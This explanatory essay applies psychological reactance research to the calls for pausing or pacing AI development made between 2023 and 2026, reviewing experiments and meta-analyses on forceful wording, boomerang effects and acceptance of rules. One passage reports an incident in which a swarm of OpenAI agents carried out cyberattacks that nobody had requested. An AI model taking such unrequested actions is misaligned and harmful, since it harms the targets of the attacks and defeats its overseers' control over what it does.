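# Psychological reactance to calls to pause or stop AI development

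## What is reactance, and what have AI developers been asked to do?

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that has been threatened or removed, and people feel it as anger and hostile thoughts. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in his 1966 book *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*, and researchers have since used it to explain why health campaigns, sales pitches and bans sometimes fail. Reactance may also affect responses to calls for a pause in AI development, which scientists and campaigners have made several times since 2023. A pause means halting some defined part of development for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The people these campaigners most need to convince are AI developers, meaning the researchers, engineers and executives who build AI models, especially at the frontier labs, the companies with the most capable models. A warning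 meant to make developers careful is also a demand that they stop work they have chosen to do. If Brehm was right, some of them may defend that work harder after reading the warning.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, described something similar in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 "used off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wrote that a backlash was clearly inevitable. Off-putting language might well arouse reactance, but thin evidence would also put off a reader who felt no reactance. No known experiment separates these two causes in AI developers, or measures reactance in them at all, so the theory has to come from studies of other people.

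### Brehm's four steps

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes reactance theory as a sequence: a freedom, a threat to that freedom or its removal, reactance, and restoration of the freedom.

Brehm used "freedom" to mean a specific behavior that people have engaged in before, can engage in now or could engage in later, including holding an opinion. People must know about the freedom and feel able to exercise it, so they don't feel reactance over losing an option they never thought was theirs.

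Then something threatens or eliminates the freedom. An outright ban eliminates it, while a threat limits the behavior without making it impossible. Trying to persuade someone counts as a threat because it presses them toward one option. Even a favor can be a threat if the recipient feels pressed to return it.

People act on reactance in several ways. They may do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Engs and Hanson in which underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. They may watch or encourage other people doing it. They may also become openly hostile to whoever threatened their freedom, or attack that person's credibility. Reactance can also change only their attitudes. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* that people often come to value the forbidden option more and the one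 pressed on them less.

The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* illustrates this with a 1966 experiment by Thomas Hammock and Brehm. They let children believe that they could choose among several candy bars, then threatened their freedom to choose one of the bars. The children then wanted that bar more.

The strength of the reaction should depend on how much the freedom matters to the person and how severe the threat is. Experiments support the prediction about severity fairly well, and they also suggest that people push back harder when they can tell that someone is trying to persuade them. Other predictions by Brehm have had less testing. For example, he expected more reactance when a threat affects a larger share of a person's freedoms, but Rosenberg and colleagues found one early study that supported this, one that didn't, and little research since.

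Giving reasons for a restriction seems to delay people's reaction to it. Sittenthaler and colleagues, whose work Steindl and colleagues review, asked people to imagine that someone had barred them from viewing an apartment they might have wanted to rent. Participants' heart rates rose immediately when the restriction seemed unjustified, but later when they heard reasons for it. A well-argued restriction may therefore give people a moment to think before they get irritated, though this study tested only an imagined restriction on viewing an apartment.

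Reactance as described so far is a passing state, but clinical psychologists added the idea of trait reactance, a person's standing tendency to see and resist threats to freedom. It is usually measured with a questionnaire called the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a version with items such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". The trait can determine whether a message arouses the state at all. When Soveri and colleagues (2024) told people that COVID-19 vaccination was mandatory rather than voluntary, only those high in trait reactance reported more state reactance. Some psychologists suspect that the questionnaires mostly measure negative emotion rather than a distinct trait. No known survey has tested whether people who join frontier labs score high in trait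 reactance.

### A researcher told to stop training large models

A statement that everyone "must" stop training large models uses freedom-threatening language, which is wording that leaves the reader no choice. For a researcher at a frontier lab, it threatens at least three freedoms: choosing which problems to work on, publishing results that depend on large models, and continuing a career built on a skill that few employers can use. These are freedoms in Brehm's sense because the researcher exercises them now and expects to keep doing so. A doctoral student without access to that much computing power never had the option of training such a model, and so should feel less reactance to the same words.

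The freedom to develop AI may also matter a great deal to developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he has worked on AI for twelve years because he thinks it could greatly improve human life, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. To someone who sees the work that way, stopping would mean giving up a chance to improve people's lives as well as changing jobs.

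An open letter has no legal force, so it can only threaten these freedoms, whereas a statute could eliminate some of them. The letter is also obviously meant to persuade. If reactance follows, the researcher gets angry and starts thinking of counterarguments. The researcher might then try to restore the threatened freedom by starting the next training run sooner, deciding that the work is more important than it seemed before, dismissing the signatories as "doomers", or cheering when another lab releases a bigger model. Colleagues whose own projects are safe might react in similar ways, because people can feel reactance on behalf of someone else. Steindl and colleagues call this vicarious reactance and report that it takes more reflection and builds more slowly than direct reactance.

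Each of these behaviors also has ordinary causes. Labs start training runs early because they have competitors, and people dismiss arguments they find weak. Reactance is the better explanation only if the behavior increases after the threat, and by more than it would have after a gentler request for the same thing.

Findings on reactance should also be applied to AI developers with caution because most research on reactance to persuasive messages concerns health messages to students and the general public, about drinking, smoking, sunscreen or vaccination. A frontier researcher asked to stop work stands to lose a livelihood, while a student asked to drink less stands to lose some evenings out, so reactance should be stronger in the researcher. But the researcher also knows more about the subject of the warning than most of the people who signed it, and can judge it on its merits in a way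 that few readers of a health poster can. The health studies cannot show which of these differences matters more.

### Resistance and the boomerang effect

Reactance can weaken a message's effect or reverse it. In the first case, called resistance, the message persuades a person less than a milder one would have. In the second, called a boomerang effect, the person moves away from the position the message argues for, so saying nothing would have worked better. An experimenter can detect resistance by comparing two messages, but detecting a boomerang effect requires either a group that saw no message or a measurement of people's views before they saw it.

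Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, measured students' opinions before threatening their freedom to choose a side. They recruited 99 female students at Duke University and analyzed the answers of 90. Each student first rated her agreement with a list of opinions on 31-point scales. She then learned that she would write short essays on five of the issues, and that a partner in another room would decide which side both of them took, at least on the first essay. The experimenter brought her a note about federal aid to church-run schools, forged to look like it came from the partner.

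In the note, the partner always chose the side the student already favored. The control group got a polite version: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." Everyone else got an order: "I've decided we will both agree with this." (Students on the other side of the issue got the same notes with "disagree".) Some of the students who got the order expected the partner to decide on all five essays, while others expected to choose for themselves after the first.

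Students who got the polite note moved 1.37 points further toward their own side. Those who expected a single order moved 0.27 points away from theirs, but chance could explain the difference between these two groups. Those who expected orders on all five essays moved 4.17 points away from their original opinion. In that group, 63% of students moved away from their original opinion, compared with 30% in the control group.

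No participant had to defend something she disbelieved, so disagreement with the content cannot explain the retreat. Dislike of the partner cannot explain it either, because all three groups rated the partner as about equally likable and competent. This is good evidence that orders alone can produce a boomerang effect, but it comes from one small study of students with almost nothing at stake, and a single order was not enough to produce the effect.

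That last detail may apply to AI. A developer who expects a six-month pause to become permanent resembles the students who expected five orders, while one who expects it to end after six months resembles those who expected one. Some developers do worry that a pause would become permanent. One OpenAI employee signed a statement on slowing AI in July 2026 and still promised followers to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the comment in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

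Sensenig and Brehm did not expect boomerangs to be common. A message may contain good information, its source may be an expert, and the audience may not care much about the freedom in question. Reactance then cancels only part of the persuasion. A pause letter could likewise move developers toward caution, but less than a softer letter would have. It is hard to tell such a letter from one that had no effect or did mild harm, because no one measured the same developers' opinions before and after the letter, or found a comparable group who never heard of it.

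### Threats to freedom and threats of harm

A pause call usually combines a threat of harm, the danger it describes, with a threat to freedom, the request to stop. Psychologists mostly study warnings of danger separately, as fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act against it. Reactance also differs from fear in that it involves anger, which Steindl and colleagues link to approach (the drive to move toward a goal) rather than avoidance (the drive to withdraw). They considered how fear and reactance interact a question for future research. So when a developer reacts badly to a pause call, one cannot tell from the reaction alone which threat caused it.

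Two documents from 2023 come close to separating the threat from AI from the threat of being restricted. The open letter of that March asked for a pause. The Statement on AI Risk, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), made the more frightening claim, that AI could cause extinction, but asked for no restriction. According to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to back the pause letter, while company leaders did back the statement on extinction.

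The threat to freedom could explain this pattern, but so could executives protecting their businesses, since, unlike a sentence about extinction, a pause would have cost them money. Or they may have accepted the danger but thought a pause was the wrong remedy. The comparison makes it unlikely that talk of catastrophe alone deterred them, but it is only weak evidence that reactance did.

### The calls from 2023 to 2026

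Four calls mark how the request to developers has changed.

- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- In October 2025 the institute published a statement, quoted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
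- In July 2026, after Anthropic had argued in June for the option to slow or pause, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
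- On September 12, 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models, though progress "will still seem fast".

In 2026, developers themselves favored the word "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. By then, some of the people whom the 2023 letter had asked to stop were making requests of their own. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Amodei said he changed his mind later that year because of how fast AI had begun to help build better AI, and because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

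In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that he still considers the 2023 letter premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. On this account, his earlier opposition was a judgment about the technology, and he revised it when the technology changed. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence against reactance, because people can feel reactance without recognizing it, and a reactant person would also give timing as a reason.

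The reception of the September essay is hard to reconcile with a simple account of reactance based on wording. "Must" is on the standard list of words that arouse reactance, and Amodei put it in his title. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk both backed the essay the same day.

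## How much resistance does forceful wording cause?

Altman and Musk may have welcomed Amodei's "must" because they already agreed with him, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the word affects people who don't. Researchers have tested forceful wording in dozens of experiments, mostly with health advice. No known experiment has tested it on AI developers. On average, forceful wording makes people somewhat angrier and seems to make the message slightly less persuasive, but it seldom turns them against the advice altogether.

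### Measuring reactance

For decades nobody measured reactance directly. Jack Brehm and Sharon Brehm wrote in 1981 that it couldn't be done, and that researchers could only assume reactance existed and predict its effects. Researchers therefore inferred it from people's reactions, such as wanting the forbidden option more or attacking whoever forbade it. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) notes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that it became too common to blame reactance whenever a message failed. That reasoning is circular, and so is treating every angry reply to a pause letter as reactance.

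In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen published a way to measure reactance. Participants read a message and then rate four statements about threat to freedom. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the statements, which include "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to make a decision for me". Participants also rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them, from 0 (none of the feeling) to 4 (a great deal).

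Negative thoughts take more work to measure. Participants write down whatever went through their minds as they read. Research assistants then split the answers into single thoughts, remove feelings and anything irrelevant, and count the negative thoughts that remain. The coding is slow, and a thought like "Is this claim true?" could express doubt or curiosity. Many later researchers have let participants code their own thoughts, or have just asked them how negative their thoughts were.

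Dillard and Shen also asked how anger and negative thoughts relate to reactance. Reactance might consist only of negative thoughts, only of anger, or of both, with each reducing persuasion separately. A fourth possibility, the "intertwined" model, is that both are signs of one underlying state, as fever and a cough can both be signs of flu. Researchers who use this model estimate the underlying state from what anger and negative thoughts have in common, and don't try to separate their effects.

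Each model predicts a different pattern of correlations, so Dillard and Shen compared these patterns with data from two experiments, one on flossing and one on students' drinking. The intertwined model fitted best in both, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally.

The communication researcher Stephen Rains tested the model again in 2013 with pooled data from 20 studies and 4,942 participants. He compared five models, and the intertwined one performed best, according to *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions*. Not all researchers agree. *Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance* cites work by Erceg-Hurn and Steed that treated reactance purely as an emotion, and work by Tukachinsky and Sangalang that found it consisted mainly of negative thoughts.

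A harder problem is that people get angry at messages for many reasons, including bad grammar and poor choice of font (Reynolds-Tylus). Researchers therefore also measure perceived threat, which they expect to come before the anger. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, found that this order explained the answers of 955 people better than the alternatives did.

Even so, the measure picks up other kinds of resistance. Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, showed 190 people a mock social media post in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended COVID-19 vaccination. Some versions included a joke. The joke didn't make people feel their freedom was more threatened, but it did make them angrier and more negative once the researchers accounted for how funny they found it. Richards and colleagues suspect it made the agency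 look flippant.

The same thing could happen in a survey of AI developers. A researcher who thinks a pause letter misunderstands how labs train models might report irritation and many negative thoughts without feeling that the letter threatened their freedom. Reactance would be a plausible explanation only if that researcher also agreed with statements such as "The letter tried to make a decision for me".

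### The average effect of forceful wording

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read either a mild or a forceful version of the same message. Richards and colleagues used "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible" as the mild version and "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" as the forceful one. Perceived threat averaged 3.09 on a seven-point scale after the mild version and 3.97 after the forceful one. Because assignment was random, the wording is the likely cause of the difference.

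Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 33 such studies from 28 articles published between 2005 and 2024. They expressed the results as correlations (*r*), which run from –1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. When one variable is which version a person read, *r* measures the gap between the two groups' averages relative to how much people vary.

| What Li and Shi compared | Number of effect sizes | Average *r* |
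|---|---|---|
| Forceful or mild wording, and anger | 28 | .21 |
| Forceful or mild wording, and negative thoughts | 25 | .17 |
| Forceful or mild wording, and reactance (both signs together) | 53 | .20 |
| Gain or loss framing, and reactance | 12 | –.02 |
| Anger, and persuasion | 42 | –.23 |
| Negative thoughts, and persuasion | 39 | –.18 |

The .20 for reactance appears to combine the anger and negative-thought results above it, since their counts add up to its count (28 + 25 = 53). It is therefore probably not a third independent finding.

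For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .20 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations between their averages. The usual conversion is *d* = 2*r* / √(1 – *r*²), or 0.40 / 0.98. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the people who read the forceful version report more reactance than the average reader of the mild one, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap is about a third of a point. An effect of that size is easy to detect in a large group but does little to predict how any one person will react.

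Framing seems to matter much less. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of following the advice, and a loss-framed one describes the losses from ignoring it. A pause letter could promise time to make AI safe, or warn of disaster if nobody slows down. Li and Shi found no significant difference in anger, negative thoughts or reactance between the two. They had only 12 effect sizes, six for anger and six for negative thoughts, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, whether a letter gives orders probably affects reactance more than its framing does.

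*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is another meta-analysis, covering 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. It examined each link in the sequence from forceful wording to perceived threat, reactance and persuasion. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that each link held. The association between perceived threat and reactance was strong, while the one between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak. Studies that measured only anger gave much the same results as those that measured only negative thoughts, so the dispute over the intertwined model may not matter much in practice.

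Ma and colleagues also counted the forceful features in each message, including imperatives, exclamation points, sweeping claims and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. The count didn't predict how strongly people reacted. If this holds for AI, counting the forceful features in a pause letter won't help a campaigner predict how readers will react. According to Petrova, Ma's team suggested positive framing as a way to sound urgent without provoking people. If positive framing means talking about gains, Li and Shi's result gives that advice little support. The two teams probably drew on many of the same experiments, so where their results agree, they provide less confirmation than two independent datasets would.

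Results also vary widely around both averages. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, an organ donation experiment with 1,350 participants, forceful wording raised perceived threat by only 0.1 to 0.2 points and left anger almost unchanged. Anger differed more by framing, averaging about 2.0 after loss-framed messages and 1.8 after gain-framed ones. In *Don’t touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings, wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in anger, compared with about 4% for Li and Shi's average (.21 squared).

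### From anger to lost persuasion

Campaigners care about anger mainly because it might make people less willing to agree. Li and Shi's figures allow a rough estimate of how much anger reduces a message's persuasiveness.

Forceful wording correlates with anger at .21, and anger correlates with persuasion at –.23. Multiplying the two gives about –.05 for the path from wording through anger to persuasion. Converted as before, that is a loss of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The average reader of the forceful message would be about as persuaded as someone at the 46th percentile of those who read the mild one.

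The same calculation for negative thoughts gives .17 × –.18, or about –.03. Adding this to the figure for anger would give –.08, but if anger and negative thoughts are signs of one state, this would count some of the resistance twice.

The product is only an approximation, partly because the two correlations come from different sets of results. If anger reduced persuasion most in the experiments where wording caused the most anger, the average loss would be larger than the product of the two averages. A proper calculation would also use the link between anger and persuasion among people who read the same version. That correction is probably small, because wording explains so little of the variation in anger.

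A bigger problem is that the second link is only a correlation, because experimenters can randomly assign wording but not anger. Someone who never intended to drink less may be irritated by advice to do so and reject it, but would have rejected it just as firmly without the irritation. Participants usually report their anger and their attitude in the same questionnaire, so disagreement might cause the anger. Richards and colleagues concede that the direction of the effect in their own data rests on theory, not on their method. If earlier disagreement explains part of the –.23, the true path through anger is weaker than –.05. Likewise, a developer who already considered a pause a mistake would probably be both angrier at a pause letter and less persuaded by it, however politely the campaigners wrote it.

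An order can anger people, but it can also show them that the matter is urgent or make clear what they should do. Krpan and Dolan (2021), in *You Must Stay at Home!*, separated some of these effects. In autumn 2020 they asked 1,969 people in the UK to choose a COVID-19 recommendation they could follow better, such as washing their hands often. One group got no further message. Another read a request to try their best, with a reminder that they were not obliged to. The third read that they "absolutely must" follow the recommendation under every circumstance.

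Participants then rated their intention to comply from 0 to 10. The average was 5.16 with no message, 6.38 after the request and 5.74 after the order. The order made people feel more threatened and angrier at the message, and Krpan and Dolan estimate that these two reactions lowered intentions by about 0.9 points compared with no message. But the order also raised intentions by about 1.5 points in other ways, so its net effect was positive, about half that of the request.

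That comparison may make the request look more effective than it was. People who read the request also had to state whether they intended to comply, which might have strengthened their intention, while those who read the order only had to confirm that they had understood it. When Krpan and Dolan asked participants a few days later what they had done, they found no reliable difference between the groups.

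*Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* reports similarly mixed effects from statements that didn't include instructions. Wording that expressed more certainty that alcohol causes cancer caused more reactance, which partly offset the wording's effect on how risky people thought drinking was.

### Do messages backfire outright?

In Krpan and Dolan's experiment, people resisted the order but showed no boomerang effect. Some individual experiments have found one. Besides Sensenig and Brehm's, *Don't Tread on Me* cites a 1991 study by Bensley and Wu in which forceful messages against drinking increased college students' alcohol consumption more than mild ones did.

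Climate research has enough comparisons with people who saw no message to test whether messages commonly backfire. Chinn and Hart reported in 2021 that people who read about the scientific consensus on climate change felt more reactance than people who read nothing, mainly because Republicans did. They warned that such messages might harden opposition to climate action. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 US experiments, with 19,200 participants in total, to test whether attitudes moved in the opposite of the intended direction. Each experiment compared consensus messages with a control group that saw nothing about climate change.

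On average, the messages moved attitudes slightly in the intended direction, by 0.09 standard deviations (*g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples). The effect was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for conservatives ran from –0.003 to 0.13, so the messages may have barely changed conservatives' attitudes, but a sizable average backfire is very unlikely.

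Some individual messages might still backfire, because Rode and colleagues estimated that the true effect on conservatives in a new experiment could plausibly fall between –0.06 and 0.19. They also warn that 20 samples are too few to detect a modest difference between political groups. But their results cast doubt on the idea that reactance makes these messages weak. The messages had little effect on liberals either, and other kinds of climate message worked about equally well for both groups.

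Climate messages resemble AI warnings more closely than health advice does in one respect, because they describe a danger that everyone shares. But telling people what most scientists believe doesn't order them to do anything, so the synthesis is more relevant to the 2023 statement that AI could cause extinction than to the letter that asked labs to pause. Krpan and Dolan's orders are a closer comparison for the letter. A forceful pause letter might win over fewer developers than a polite one, or it might leave developers keener to build AI than if nobody had written to them. Both bodies of evidence make the first outcome more likely than the second.

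### Applying the results to AI developers

The size of the effect depends on the reader and the topic. Ma and colleagues found that it varied with participants' age and gender and with the type of sample. In *The Impact of Behavioral Topic on Psychological Reactance*, an experiment with 765 people, the amount of reactance differed even between two health topics, college drinking and sexually transmitted disease. An average across health topics is therefore a poor guide to how strongly developers would react to a letter about AI.

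The alcohol and cancer study gives some reason to doubt the prediction from Brehm's theory that developers would react more strongly than most people. In that study, reactance consistently weakened the message's effect only among people who were not heavy drinkers, even though heavy drinkers had more to give up. One result can't overturn the prediction, but the people with the most at stake may not always show the most reactance.

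Most health advice also concerns a choice that readers can make alone and that mainly affects them. A pause is meant to protect other people and works only if competing labs stop too. Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues left out studies of behavior that benefits others, such as organ donation, to keep people's motives comparable. In another of Krpan and Dolan's experiments, with 1,719 people, an order increased the sense of threat less among those who thought their choices could affect society. Developers who believe their work endangers everyone might likewise mind the word "must" less than colleagues who don't.

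The need for others to stop also makes reactance harder to measure. If a developer reads a pause letter and thinks "our competitors won't stop," a researcher coding the responses would count that negative thought toward reactance, even though it might be a correct prediction.

In most of these experiments, participants read one short message and answer questions straight away, whereas developers have been hearing calls to pause since 2023, from strangers and from people they work with. Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues think small effects could build up as people hear more bossy health advice, eventually making them resistant to such advice in general. Repetition could also make "must" so familiar that nobody minds it, or give people time to absorb good arguments. So we can't estimate the effect of repeated calls by multiplying –.05 by the number of pause letters a developer has read.

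## When do people accept a limit on what they may do?

Opponents can still defeat calls to pause AI, which may matter more than how the calls are worded or how often developers hear them. A developer who hates a proposed pause can argue, lobby or carry on as before, whereas a driver who hates a new speed limit has to live with it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tested whether the chance of defeating a restriction changes what people think of it.

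Reactance theory predicts that people will push back against a restriction, but research on rationalization suggested that they talk themselves into liking whatever they are stuck with. Laurin and colleagues proposed that the response depends on absoluteness, meaning how certain it is that a restriction will take effect and cannot be avoided. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin explained that fighting a restriction nobody can beat wastes effort, but if people might beat it, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates them to try.

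### Two experiments on drivers

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The remaining students read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

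Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more (p = .04), and those who thought officials might still reject it liked them less, though this decrease narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Both effects were clearer among students who often drove in the city, and were about equal in size (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and –0.40, both p = .02). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect, presumably because they had little to lose.

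A law that is sure to pass might seem better because nobody appears to oppose it, which could explain people's views without reactance or rationalization. To test this, Laurin and colleagues ran another experiment with 258 US residents, about a ban on using a cell phone while driving. Some participants read that the ban was certain. Others read that there was a small or reasonable chance that officials would vote it down, and a control group read only about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Half of each group read about the United States and half about India. If participants judged the law only by how much opposition it faced, an Indian ban should have changed their views as much as an American one.

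Americans who read that a ban on using a phone while driving was certain to take effect at home said that such phone use mattered less to them than did those who read about the same ban in India. Those who read that the American ban might still fail said that such phone use mattered more to them. A small chance of failure had about the same effect as a reasonable one.

For each comparison between two groups in this experiment, the article lists degrees of freedom that would fit a comparison among four, and its p-values match them. If the F statistics are otherwise right, recalculating the p-values for two groups leaves all the differences between the American and Indian versions significant. But against the American control group, the p-value for the certain ban rises from .02 to about .06, and the one for the very likely ban rises from .04 to about .10. The overall pattern holds up, because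 the effect of the type of ban clearly depended on the country (p < .001), but the evidence that people moved in both directions from a neutral starting point is weaker than it appears in the article.

Laurin and colleagues described an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent, but their experiments varied only certainty. Permanence matters for AI because a pause is usually temporary. Under their definition, a six-month pause is less absolute than a permanent ban, so we would expect developers to resist it more. Sensenig and Brehm found roughly the opposite pattern in students, who retreated furthest from a partner who seemed likely to decide all five essays. Both could be right if people resist a bigger loss harder while they can still prevent it, and give in once they can't. Neither study compared temporary and permanent versions of the same restriction.

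No known study repeats the 2012 experiments directly, and related work gives mixed support. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction or they had little mental capacity to spare. A campaign for a pause creates the opposite conditions, because it draws attention to the restriction and its audience has plenty of time to think about it.

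*Turning Restriction Into Change* reports an experiment with about 110 people that compared a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one relative. Reactance averaged 2.13 for the voluntary initiative and 2.28 and 2.51 for the mandatory ones, but neither increase was statistically significant. The comparison between the two mandatory versions is the one that matters here, but the article labels them inconsistently, so it is unclear which aroused more reactance. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

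### Attitudes before and after a rule takes effect

Laurin later studied real events by surveying people just before and just after they happened, as Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes. In 2014 Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 in the week after it. Those who answered later liked the ban more. In 2015 Laurin surveyed 127 smokers two days before an Ontario ban on smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 two days after it.

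The smokers had already reported in an earlier survey how often they smoked in those places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, people who answered before the ban gave about the same figure, but people who answered after it remembered smoking there less than they had said. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the ban seem less of a loss. They might also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal.

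People might warm to a rule simply because it turns out better than they feared. To test this, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Afterwards, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative, even among those who said they had learned nothing new. This makes new information a less likely explanation, but an inauguration, unlike a rule, doesn't restrict what people may do.

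The largest body of evidence comes from Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They used survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with another 4,629. The survey covered 26 European countries in 2005 and 2006, and Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* describes the results for three that introduced workplace smoking bans between the two waves. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but didn't fall significantly in Spain, where the ban was only partial. Granulo and colleagues suspect that loopholes in the Spanish ban kept people arguing about it. That would fit the idea that people accept a limit more readily when it is absolute, but the three countries could differ in many other ways.

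In the experiments, half the participants read about a policy due to start in a year and half read that it had started a year ago. The policies included taxes on meat, alcohol and cars, a vaccine mandate, a speed limit on German motorways and a ban on commuting by car. Resistance, measured mostly as anger at the government, was 16% lower on average among those who read that the policy was already in place. In the vaccine and speed limit experiments, it was lower regardless of what people thought of vaccines or speed limits in general.

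Granulo and colleagues argue that resistance drops because people think about their personal losses before a change and more about the benefits to society afterward. Their experiments support this, since asking participants to write about their personal losses increased resistance and telling them about the benefits to society reduced it. But participants only imagined that a year had passed. They may also have taken the policy's survival through a year of criticism as a sign that it worked.

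These results partly conflict with those from 2012. Laurin's students accepted a law before it took effect, as long as they knew it was coming, while Granulo's participants were still angry about a policy with a start date, perhaps because they doubted that the government would go through with it. If acceptance depends on certainty, resistance to a pause on AI should fall when legislators pass it. But if people first have to stop dwelling on their losses, resistance could last until the pause takes effect, or for months afterward.

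Opposition doesn't always fade, and one exception closely matches the speed limit experiment. In September 2023 the Welsh government lowered the default limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles per hour. TransportXtra reports that 80% of adults supported the idea in an earlier survey of 1,002 people. Polls found 54% of voters opposed in October 2023 and 72% in July 2024, according to Woods and Musselwhite (2026) in *Why has the 20mph limit become such a political issue*. They warn that a lack of consistent polling makes the trend hard to follow, but the law was plainly unpopular ten months after it took effect.

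The Welsh 20mph limit was also far from absolute. Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition to repeal it, and two parties campaigning in the May 2026 Welsh election promised to reverse it. In YouGov's *Seven in ten Welsh people oppose the default 20mph speed limit*, 40% of drivers admitted breaking the limit most or all of the time, and 60% of the public found it unclear which roads it covered. If people accept limits because they are absolute, they should keep resisting a law like this one.

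A simpler explanation is that people thought the law did little good. About half told YouGov that it made pedestrians safer, but few saw any other benefit. Woods and Musselwhite report better safety figures than many assumed, with casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads 25.8% lower in 2024 than in 2022. They also cite an analysis of posts on X that found less hostility six months after the change than at its start. So some people's attitudes may have softened, though a majority remained opposed.

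Opinion on New York's toll for driving into central Manhattan was equally uneven. In December 2024, shortly before the toll began, 51% of voters across the state opposed it and 29% supported it (NY1, 2025). By early March, only 40% wanted to eliminate it and 33% wanted to keep it, though the pollsters had changed the question. Siena College (2025) then found that 41% wanted to eliminate it and 39% wanted to keep it in May, compared with 44% and 37% in its next poll. The federal government was trying to cancel the toll at the time, so voters had good reason to think it might not last.

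Research on British walking and cycling schemes is similarly mixed. The *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* found that support rose or opposition fell after some schemes, but not equally across social groups. Most of this evidence was based on limited data.

Absoluteness can explain both Scotland and Wales, but perhaps too easily. One can always say afterwards that people who accepted a rule thought it was settled and that those who didn't thought they could still overturn it. To test the explanation, researchers have to ask people beforehand how certain they think the rule is. Laurin's experiments controlled this certainty directly, but none of the polls on Wales or New York measured it.

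### What this predicts for a pause on AI

If AI developers react as these drivers and smokers did, they would resist a pause most while campaigners and legislators are still arguing about it, and less once it is settled law. Their objections during the campaign would then overstate how much they would mind the rule later. Telling them that a pause is very likely wouldn't reduce their resistance much, because in the phone experiment a small chance that the restriction would be defeated provoked about as much resistance as a larger one.

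A pause that nobody expects to happen shouldn't provoke much reactance, because it hardly threatens anyone's freedom. If so, developers should have minded the 2023 letter less than a bill with real support in a legislature. Greater hostility to the bill would support the theory, but ordinary lobbying could also explain it, since companies rarely spend money fighting proposals they expect to fail.

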